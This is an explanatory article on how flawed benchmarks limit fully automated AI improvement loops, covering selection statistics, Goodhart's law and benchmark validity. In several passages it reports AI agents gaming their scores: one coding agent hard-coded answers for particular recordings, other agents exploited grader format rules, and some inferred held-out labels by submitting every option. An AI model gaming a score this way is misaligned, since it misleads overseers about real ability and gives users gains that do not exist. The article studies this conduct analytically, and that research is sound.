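# Whether flawed benchmarks limit the gains from fully automated AI improvement loops

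## How an automated improvement loop depends on its score

An automated improvement loop improves an AI system by repeatedly changing it and measuring the result. An AI agent, a language model running in a cycle with tools such as a code editor and a terminal, proposes a change to the system. A program then scores the changed system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The loop keeps the change if the score rises and discards it otherwise, and the agent then tries another. The loop is fully automated if no person chooses, judges or corrects individual changes while it runs, though people may have built the benchmark and started the run. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion. It allows other models to act as teachers or judges, as long as the loop needs no human labelling or correction once it starts.

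When nobody checks the changes, the loop's gains depend heavily on how closely the score tracks how well the system does the tasks people care about. Benchmarks have wrong answers in their keys, loopholes, and tasks that only loosely resemble real work. The dispute is over how much these faults limit the gains, given that the agent's ability, the search method, the compute and the data also limit them.

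AI companies have automated a fast-growing part of their research, but not all of it. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but ran no measured part of it with full autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. In an earlier post in that series, OpenAI wrote that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

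### One turn of a loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a small automated improvement loop called *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). He gave a coding agent a working script that trains a small language model on one graphics card, and left the agent to work on it alone overnight. Three files matter. The agent may not change the first, which holds the data preparation and scoring code. It may change anything in the second, which holds the model and its training procedure. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by the human.

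A turn begins when the agent picks an idea, say a different batch size, and edits the training file. The edited file is a candidate, one proposed version of the system. The script then trains a model for exactly five minutes, whatever the change was, so that a bigger network gets no extra time. Next comes the evaluator, the part that turns a candidate into a score. Here it is the fixed scoring code, which runs the trained model over text kept apart from training and computes the validation bits per byte:

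bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ p over the text) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A model that predicts better needs fewer bits, so lower is better. If the number falls, the edited file becomes the new starting point. If it does not, the agent discards the edit. At five minutes a run this makes about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred in a night.

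The record preserves what the agent learned from a failed edit. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a similar loop that searches for statistical models people can interpret. Its agent keeps a spreadsheet of every idea and its scores, and its instructions tell it not to stop and ask a human whether to continue. The record, and the agent's ability to read it, separate these loops from the older automated tuning known as AutoML, which mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the older methods were far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments (Kahn, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, 2026).

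Over two days, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. As Kahn points out, the agent was tuning a model much smaller than itself, so the improvements didn't make the agent any better at the next experiment.

### What a loop can change

Karpathy's loop changes a training recipe. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) used a loop to change three recipes, two for language models and one for an image classifier that has to reach a set accuracy as fast as possible. Its loop improved all three with no person involved in the search, and the agents did not control the measurement.

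Other loops change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Athanor* (2026) records one iteration of such a loop in detail. Twelve hours into a run, an event in the training log reactivated the agent. It compared the model's answers before training with those after 25 steps and found that many still ran on until they hit the length limit. On five of its six tasks, the development test had the model always pick the most likely next word, a setting under which it tended to repeat itself. In training, the model had been choosing its words partly at random. So the agent rewrote the training code to generate a quarter of the practice answers with the test's setting. Repeating itself less presumably makes the model better for anyone who uses that setting, but the gain may be small for everyone else. The agent had no need to find out, because the score it was trying to raise used that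 setting.

A loop can also change the agent's own code (its prompts, tools and memory). Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe how the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, edits itself, runs a test suite, and keeps whichever version passes more tests. Here the improved system does make the next edit. Iacob and colleagues' own system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also replaces its evaluators during the run.

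### What benchmarks are for

People use the word "benchmark" for numbers with different purposes. A benchmark can be a training signal, as in reinforcement learning, where the score of each answer is used to update the weights. It can be a selection rule that decides which finished candidates survive. It can also be a report to outsiders such as customers, investors and regulators. Karpathy's experiment used a separate number for each purpose. The small model learned from its errors on the training text, the experiment selected edits by bits per byte on other text, and the result that made the news was the 11% saving on the larger model.

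The damage from an error in an answer key depends on how the key is used. A model that trains on the key learns the error. If the key is used only to select among candidates, the error biases the choice, perhaps only slightly. If the company only publishes the score, the error misleads readers but doesn't change the system. A high published score can also be a poor guide to how well a model does real work. According to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research organisation tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results. This matters to anyone who relies on the index to buy a model, but it would limit an improvement loop only if somebody also used the index to choose between candidates.

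*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) describes how data teams run a model on a benchmark, read the transcripts to find where it failed, and write new training tasks that target those failures. The benchmark then shapes the training signal even though the model never trains on the test questions.

### Ceiling, slowdown and misdirection

In its strong form, the thesis is that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", as Iacob and colleagues put it. They argue that the loop keeps only what scores higher, so only differences that the test registers can accumulate. Once the best candidates all score near the top, a state known as saturation, the test no longer ranks them. The loop then has no basis for choosing among them, so they conclude that no further true gain is possible. In their experiments with a fixed evaluation, long searches did stall, with all candidates looking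 about equally good.

The last step of the argument is weakened by the fact that a loop can improve a system somewhat more than its test can show. A change that raises a score usually has other effects, and some of them may be useful. Karpathy's agent chose edits by training a small model for five minutes, which is a crude proxy for a long run of a larger model, yet those edits did speed up the larger model. The model that proposes changes also brings considerable prior knowledge of what makes software or training work, and this knowledge does not come from the score. It is unclear how long a loop can keep making gains beyond what its test measures, because the selection rule does not protect gains that the test cannot detect.

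A flawed score may instead only slow the loop, so that true gains continue but each takes more search. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the current system truly passes 60% of such questions, and a candidate passes 61%. If each system's results vary independently by luck, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about seven points, so the better system scores higher only a little more than half the time. With 10,000 questions, the standard error drops to 0.7 points and the better system scores higher more than nine times in ten. A loop that uses the small test can still improve the system, but it discards many good changes and keeps many bad ones, and the larger test that reduces these errors requires a hundred times as much testing.

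The remaining possibility is misdirection, where the score improves but the true value does not. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports an accidental case in a loop for a real product. The task was to identify which verses of the Quran a speaker had recited from an error-ridden speech-recognition transcript, and to split the transcript by verse. The score was the sum of the errors, so lower was better: an empty program scored 2.0 and a near-perfect one close to zero. Two commercial coding agents had three runs each. OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.007 and Anthropic's Claude Code 0.078, but Codex achieved its lower score largely by writing the answers for particular recordings into its program. It hard-coded between 19 and 41 verse numbers per run, while Claude Code hard-coded none.

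The researchers then repeated the experiment with a held-out benchmark, a set of recordings not used in the optimisation. They told both agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising stopped, and the gap between the agents on the visible recordings closed, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, nobody can tell which of them was responsible. On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs did better than the other agent's on the main errors (0.085 against 0.121), and every agent's program matched or beat the pipeline that the team had built by hand over months. The loop could therefore deliver real gains on this task, although the extra points that Codex had earlier gained by memorising were no use to a user.

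### Ordering loops by how they check their gains

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) provide the broadest support for the thesis in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They rank formal verifiers as the most reliable evaluators, such as programs that check every step of a mathematical proof and never accept a false one. Feedback from execution comes second. It includes test suites and most benchmarks, and is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Learned judges, which are models that grade other models' work, come third because their own competence limits how well they can grade. Signals from inside the model, such as its confidence in an answer, come last. Chen and colleagues find that the systems with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement use evaluators near the top of this ranking. They conclude that the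 quality of whatever replaces human judgement in a loop limits how far the loop can improve.

They call the match between ranking and results a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law", and that caution is justified. They say researchers crowd into fields with checkers that are easy to run, because experiments there are quick and publishable, so strong results would be more common in those fields even if the checker mattered less than they think. Nearly all the papers also cover loops whose outcomes people audit, so there is much less evidence about loops that run without people.

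In a study named Mirror Loop, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round raised it again. Unlike the ranking, this was a controlled comparison, but it measured how much the text changed, not how good it became.

The other case is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran all the post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text) of a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Midway through, candidates were setting records on its development score while the outside result stayed the same. The system detected this and began counting a high development score as evidence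 against a candidate. So a flawed score need not stop a loop that has some access to a better one.

### Other limits on a loop

Even a perfect evaluator can only choose among the candidates it gets. If the model behind the agent never proposes the right change, the loop stalls, and from outside this looks much like a saturated test. Iacob and colleagues say that where a loop levels off depends on both how good the system is and how well people measure it.

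How a system searches affects its results separately from the agent's ability. Chen and colleagues cite controlled studies in which success depended heavily on how the system split its budget between many shallow attempts and a few deep ones. They also cite a system named LEVI, in which a better search method made up for a smaller model. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that the fixed experiment cycles of autoresearch and similar systems make it hard to separate the surrounding program's contribution from the agent's ability.

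Compute limits how many experiments a loop can run. If each run takes five minutes, one graphics card can complete a hundred a night, but if each candidate needs a week of training, the loop can test only about fifty a year, one after another. How far cleverer research can make up for scarce compute is an open question. The survey reports that Whitfill and Wu, using data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024, got opposite answers from two models. Research labour could replace compute in the first model but not in the second, which accounted for the size of the largest training runs.

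Data is the limit most closely tied to the score. A training task for an agent needs a verifier that decides whether the work was done, and Luo and colleagues note that an expert still has to define a correct result. They asked five agents to write new training tasks aimed at another model's weaknesses, and none scored above 20 out of 100 with 45 minutes per task. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks failed because the other model solved them too often or never, which left it little to learn. Bad verifiers were a smaller problem. When the strongest agent got four times as long, its score rose substantially, while the cost of each usable task hardly changed.

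## What selecting on an imperfect score does to true quality

The candidate with the highest score is usually better than average, but errors in the score have usually helped it too. How much of its lead is real depends on the size and distribution of those errors. Some errors only slow progress, while others stop it or make further search harmful.

### The best of n candidates

Suppose a loop draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Write the score as

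S = V + E

where V is the true value and E is the error. Assume that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Measure V in units of its own standard deviation, with the average candidate at zero, and let ρ be the correlation between score and true value. The standard deviation of the score is then 1/ρ.

On average, the best of n scores lies m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The winner's expected score is therefore m_n/ρ. To estimate a candidate's true value from its score, multiply the score by the share of its variance that comes from true value, which is ρ². This gives

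expected true gain = ρ² × m_n/ρ = ρ × m_n

With ρ = 0.7, error and true value contribute about equally to the differences between scores. The highest score is expected to be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean score for a thousand candidates and 4.86 for a million. The expected true gains are about 2.3 and 3.4 standard deviations of true value. In those same units, the winners' scores are 4.6 and 6.9 above the mean, about twice the real gain. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for this excess and identifies it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the most.

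Noise of this kind slows a loop's gains but doesn't cap them. The expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so going from a thousand candidates to a million increases the gain by only about half. With a perfect score, a thousand candidates yield a gain of 3.2 standard deviations. At ρ = 0.7, the loop needs around 300,000 to match that. At a thousand candidates, raising ρ from 0.7 to 0.9 helps as much as searching nearly forty times as many, so a loop with plenty of compute can tolerate a mediocre score if each candidate uses little of it.

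### From one choice to a whole loop

A loop makes this choice every round, and each winner has to beat the current system rather than the average candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models each round with two more quantities: μ, the average true effect of a proposed change, and s, the spread of those effects. The best-scoring of K proposals then changes the true value by μ + ρ × s × m_K on average. With four proposals and ρ = 0.7, this is μ + 0.72s. If the average proposal lowers true value by more than 0.72s, the best-scoring one also lowers it on average.

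Rejecting every proposal that scores below the current system prevents much but not all of this harm. A proposal whose true effect is −e, scored with normal noise of standard deviation e, still scores above the current system about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured improvement averages about half of e, although it makes the system worse by e. A loop that received only such proposals would make the system steadily worse while recording every accepted change as a gain.

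Hu and Tang let small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and tested every rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped. When the winner was chosen using 16 questions, its true lead over the average of its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Even so, the loops seldom made performance worse. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's true gain was 14 points with 16 selection questions and 24 points with 256. On Banking77, which tests sorting bank customers' queries, loops with 16 questions had a measured gain of 12.5 points, but true performance ended 0.6 points below where it began, a difference within the margin of error. Noise reduced the gain from 16 questions on TREC and eliminated it on Banking77, though repeated use of the same questions also affected these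 results.

The effect is stronger on harder tasks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,030 independent improvement runs in which the loop changed the model's prompts, memories or surrounding program but not its weights. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, selection by one test run picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time. The rank correlation between candidates' scores and their true quality was 0.054. At that correlation, the formula gives a gain in true quality of about 0.14 standard deviations from selecting among a hundred candidates. In the full runs, the loops recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but careful re-testing found true changes between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

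Zeng and colleagues conclude that the loops have good proposals but stall because they cannot recognise them. In a pool of 100 written instructions, the best one raised success to 57.5%, against an average of 49.2%. But that instruction was picked because it scored highest, so its lead may be due to luck. With 160 attempts per instruction, the standard error could be as much as four points, in which case the best of 100 equally good instructions might lead by up to ten points by chance. In a separate comparison that corrects for luck and lets each task have its own best instruction, the advantage is 3.3 to 3.4 points. Good proposals did exist, but they were only slightly better than the rest. More test runs per candidate would identify them, but would take more compute. Zeng and colleagues also leave open whether the problem affects loops that evolve a program and score it deterministically,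 where steady gains have been reported.

### When extreme errors are not rare

The formula for the best of n depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, which make very large errors extraordinarily rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

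e^(tx) × P(E > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

They assume that error and true value are independent, that the error meets a slightly stricter version of this condition, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under those assumptions, they prove that

E[V | V + E ≥ c] → E[V] as c → ∞

Candidates with the most extreme scores can be no better on average than candidates picked at random. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, their average true value instead grows without bound as scores rise.

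If a candidate's score of 10 is the sum of its true value V and an error E, both standard normal, then a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If the density of the error instead falls as 1/x⁴, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0. In that case, the candidate is almost certainly an ordinary one with a very large error.

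A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 cannot have infinitely long tails, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. But a rare scoring fault can do similar damage. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000, whatever its true value, gets full marks because the scoring program crashes, and no other candidate gets full marks. If ρ = 0.7 for the rest, picking the top scorer from 1,000 candidates still gives an expected gain of about 2.1 standard deviations. The gain falls to about 1.0 with 10,000 candidates and to almost nothing with a million, because a candidate that got full marks from a crash is then nearly certain to win.

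Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Whether or Where?*, that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ. A trial with a hundred candidates therefore cannot show that a score is safe for a search through a million. The paper also describes two cases between normal and heavy-tailed error, both for a true value with an upper limit. If the error follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, each further point of error reduces the probability by the same factor. Beyond some score, a higher score is therefore no further evidence of quality, and the gain levels off. If the error is normal but larger for bad candidates than for good ones, the highest scores come mostly from bad candidates, so selecting from enough candidates can give a worse result than choosing at random.

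How often this happens in practice is unclear. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, the selected program was most likely to be correct when there were two to choose from, and about six percentage points less likely when there were 32. Many improvement loops edit code, but these reward models only read the programs, whereas a loop can usually run them.

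Heavy tails can also help, if they are in true quality rather than in the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and true quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of true quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the outcome depends on which of the two tails is thicker. If a few proposed changes bring very large improvements, selecting on even a noisy score will find them.

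### Errors the search can steer into

All of this assumes that each candidate's error is random and independent of what the search does. But an agent that reads its failures and writes the next candidate can influence the error. If a feature raises the score on most tasks without making the candidate more useful, the agent can add it, and every later round inherits it.

Zeng and colleagues checked whether the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks came from exploiting weaknesses in the evaluations. They added to the unimproved system only the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain. Across 27 pairs of model and benchmark, that instruction reproduced a median of 90% of the improvement. It typically exploited a weakness such as a grader that gave credit for only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the evaluations, the median gain from the same evolved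 systems fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The same kind of loop can therefore miss real improvements and still report enormous ones. A real improvement of a few points is too small to distinguish from noise, while a shortcut that works on nearly every task raises the score enough to be selected. The result need not harm users, and an answer in the right format may even help them a little, but the loop has searched for points that have almost nothing to do with ability. Testing on a held-out part of the same benchmark may not reveal the problem. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that found shortcuts such as giving the most frequent answer in a set of mathematics questions, and these shortcuts also worked on the held-out questions.

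### When the score no longer ranks candidates

The formula also fails when the test saturates. Suppose the best 1% of candidates all get full marks. The loop can only choose among them at random, so the average true value of its choice is 0.7 × 2.67, or about 1.9 standard deviations, whether it draws a thousand candidates or a million. Selection by that test cannot do better than this, although a harder test would separate the candidates that tied.

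When a model already scores close to full marks, the remaining differences between prompts' scores are mostly luck. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on its failures, on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The model being prompted already answered 95% of them correctly. When GEPA selected prompts using 16 questions, it reported a 6.2-point improvement, but the prompts were actually 0.9 points worse. Larger selection sets made the reported change more accurate but produced no real gain, because the model had little room to improve.

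### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These failures are all forms of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

Selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise, an effect known as regressional Goodhart or the winner's curse. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes the log of an agent that was training a model to follow instructions more exactly. The base model scored 0.47. One retrained version scored 0.52 on a sample of 50 prompts, with a standard error of 0.07, and the agent pursued this apparent gain. The gain disappeared when the agent switched to all 541 prompts, and it concluded that its training recipe was making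 the model worse.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, Karpathy's search judged each edit by a five-minute training run. A much longer search using the same test could arrive at designs that learn very fast for five minutes and then stop improving. The five-minute score would be misleading for these designs, even though it would have been a good guide to ordinary ones.

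Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Competent systems tend to give answers in the required format, so correct formatting correlates with ability among unoptimised systems. A loop that adds a formatting instruction raises the score without improving ability.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second actor that has its own goals, knows how the measure works, and exploits it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* gives the example of agents that submitted a held-out question with each possible label in turn and inferred the right answer from the scores.

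The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A test with ten times as many questions would have saved the agent in *Beyond Final Scores* some wasted work from the start, but it would not change the share of marks gained by adding a format instruction.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, the proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model's score for that answer counted as its true quality.

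They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For the best of n it has an exact value:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve climbs, peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and then falls. The first term agrees with the best-of-n formula: for large n, ρ × √(2 ln n) is close to a straight line in d. Independent normal error would only make that line less steep, so the downward bend needs some other explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, since strong selection favours answers unlike those on which the proxy learned.

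They chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This was a smaller extrapolation than the increase in n implies, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. Since n grows much faster than d, small improvements in the evaluator are valuable. Moving the peak from d = 2 to d = 3 raises the number of candidates at the peak from about 150 to about 22,000.

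Larger proxies had smaller values of β and reached higher gold scores. A larger model writing the answers started with a higher gold score and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same d. So in this experiment, the limit rose with a better evaluator but hardly changed with a better generator. The experiment compared only two generator sizes, and the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating to stronger systems.

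Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that this curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design to examine what determines the peak. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain grew about as fast as √(log M). If it were proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M.

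Their theory also puts a limit on the gain, however much search is done. A judge trained on M comparisons has information about at most 2M answers, so in their model the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the spread of true values and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The model mostly leaves out a real judge's ability to generalize to answers outside its training data, so real limits are probably higher. But it shows that a fixed evaluator can limit the gain even when there is nothing to exploit.

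The other recent evidence is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges and larger answer-writing models were both associated with higher peak gold scores, whereas the size of the answer-writing model had only a weak effect in the 2022 results. It tested only 16 configurations, without repeated runs, and does not claim to have found a universal law. Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported fall for four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with up to 256 answers and the normal input format. The rise and fall found in 2022 is therefore one possible outcome, and several newer judges have not reached a peak in the ranges tested.

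The table matches each kind of error to its effect on a loop that keeps searching with the same evaluator.

| Kind of error | What more search does to true value | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise, with useful proposals among the candidates | Keeps raising it, ever more slowly | Slowdown |
| Noise that swamps small differences, with mostly harmful proposals | Can lower it while the recorded score rises | Misdirection |
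| Laplace error | Raises it to a plateau | Ceiling |
| Heavy-tailed error, or a rare fault that gives full marks | Raises it at first, then returns it towards the average | Misdirection |
| Error that is larger for bad candidates | Can take it below random choice | Misdirection |
| A shortcut the search can steer into | Leaves it nearly unchanged while the score rises | Misdirection |
| Saturation | Nothing, once the best candidates tie | Ceiling |
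| A judge trained on limited data | Raises it to a limit that grows slowly with the data | Ceiling |

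## Where benchmark scores and real ability come apart

More questions and more test runs reduce the random error in a score, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Such a test lacks construct validity, a concept psychologists developed in the 1950s for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability behind it. If a reasoning test has low construct validity, a high score may have little to do with reasoning.

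### The parts of validity in one benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark from 2024 until early 2026, has 500 tasks, each based on a real issue, such as a bug report, in an open-source project. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds only if it passes a set of tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check whether the patch fixes the issue, while others already pass and check that it doesn't break existing behavior. People often read the percentage of successful patches as the share of real software problems that a model can solve.

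That reading holds only if the tasks represent all the important parts of the ability. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 231 tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, and 75 from SymPy, a mathematics library. These two projects supply 61% of the benchmark, and all twelve projects in it use Python.

A valid score should also agree with other measures of the same ability and predict outcomes outside the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. The best models of the time already solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI speeds up developers, but METR considers the size of that effect unreliable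 because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. Developers' speed depends on much besides the model's ability to fix bugs, so it is only a rough check on the benchmark.

Narrow benchmark coverage can lead an improvement loop to produce a specialised agent. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate by ten points on Django and lowers it by five points on every other project. The overall score rises by about 1.9 points, so the loop keeps the change. Further search can keep making the agent better for Django developers and worse for everyone else. Many changes that help with one Python project will also help with others, and the narrow sample does no harm in those cases.

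### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and an initial screening by a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

Of these papers, 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their tasks from easily obtained datasets, and another 27% took some. In 81% of the benchmarks, at least part of the score came from exact matching against an answer key. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31% compared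 it with a more realistic setting.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability precisely, keep unrelated skills such as output formatting out of the score, choose tasks that represent the whole ability, and account for any reuse of older datasets. They also recommend checking whether models have seen the tasks in training, testing differences between models statistically, studying models' errors, and arguing explicitly for the benchmark's validity. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them would not predict how models handle larger numbers.

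The reviewers found a weakness in almost every paper, but this is less damning than it sounds because they recorded 21 items about each one. They also recorded what was written in the papers, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper includes no argument for its validity. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 31% figure is probably the most important one for anyone building a loop, because without a comparison to a more realistic setting, nobody can estimate the correlation between score and true value, which determines how much the loop gains by selecting for high scores.

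### Wrong keys and rigid graders

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a statistical way to find faulty questions. They assume that a model's total score is an adequate summary of its ability. It follows that the chance of model i answering question j correctly has the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − z_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability and z_j the question's difficulty. Stronger models then do better on every question, so success on any one question should go with success on the others. If weaker models tend to get a question right and stronger ones get it wrong, the question itself is suspect.

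The researchers applied this to nine benchmarks, with 40 to 91 models on each, and experts read the 50 most suspicious questions per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 had real flaws, giving the study's headline precision of 84%. The paper reports that figure as the maximum, although Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from the university's AI institute, gives it as the figure across all nine. The 84% also covers only the flagged questions. Earlier researchers had estimated that about 5% of all the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, were invalid.

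The experts found ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. A Thai exam had a wrong key because text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three. On a GSM8K problem with the answer $7, the grader marked $7.00 wrong. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, and nearly all of those had grading faults. Such errors can change how models rank. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from last on GSM8K before researchers revised the questions and second afterwards.

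Once a loop finds a formatting instruction like those Zeng and colleagues identified, it can gain nothing more from a rigid answer format, so further search does little additional harm.

Wrong answer keys distort rankings most when systems score near the top. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. Among weak systems, the wrong keys lower every score by about the same amount, and a true lead of ten percentage points shows up as 9.5. But a system that answers every question correctly scores 950, while a worse system that misses five correctly keyed questions and matches the wrong key on ten others scores 955. The loop would select the worse system, and the longer it searches, the more likely it is to find one like this.

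Truong and colleagues' method checks each question for agreement with the rest, so it cannot detect a test that measures the wrong thing throughout. It can also miss a trick that stronger models use more often than weaker ones. In several subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, many models favour "All of the above" when it is an option. It is usually correct, so they do unusually well on some of the harder questions. An improvement loop could learn the same habit, and the method might not detect it.

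### Tests that are too strict or too weak

Coding benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, and those tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

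The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, partly because every task came from a fix that maintainers had accepted. A maintainer's acceptance shows that the fix was good, but not that the tests would accept a different good fix. If no agent could pass the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, roughly 3 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

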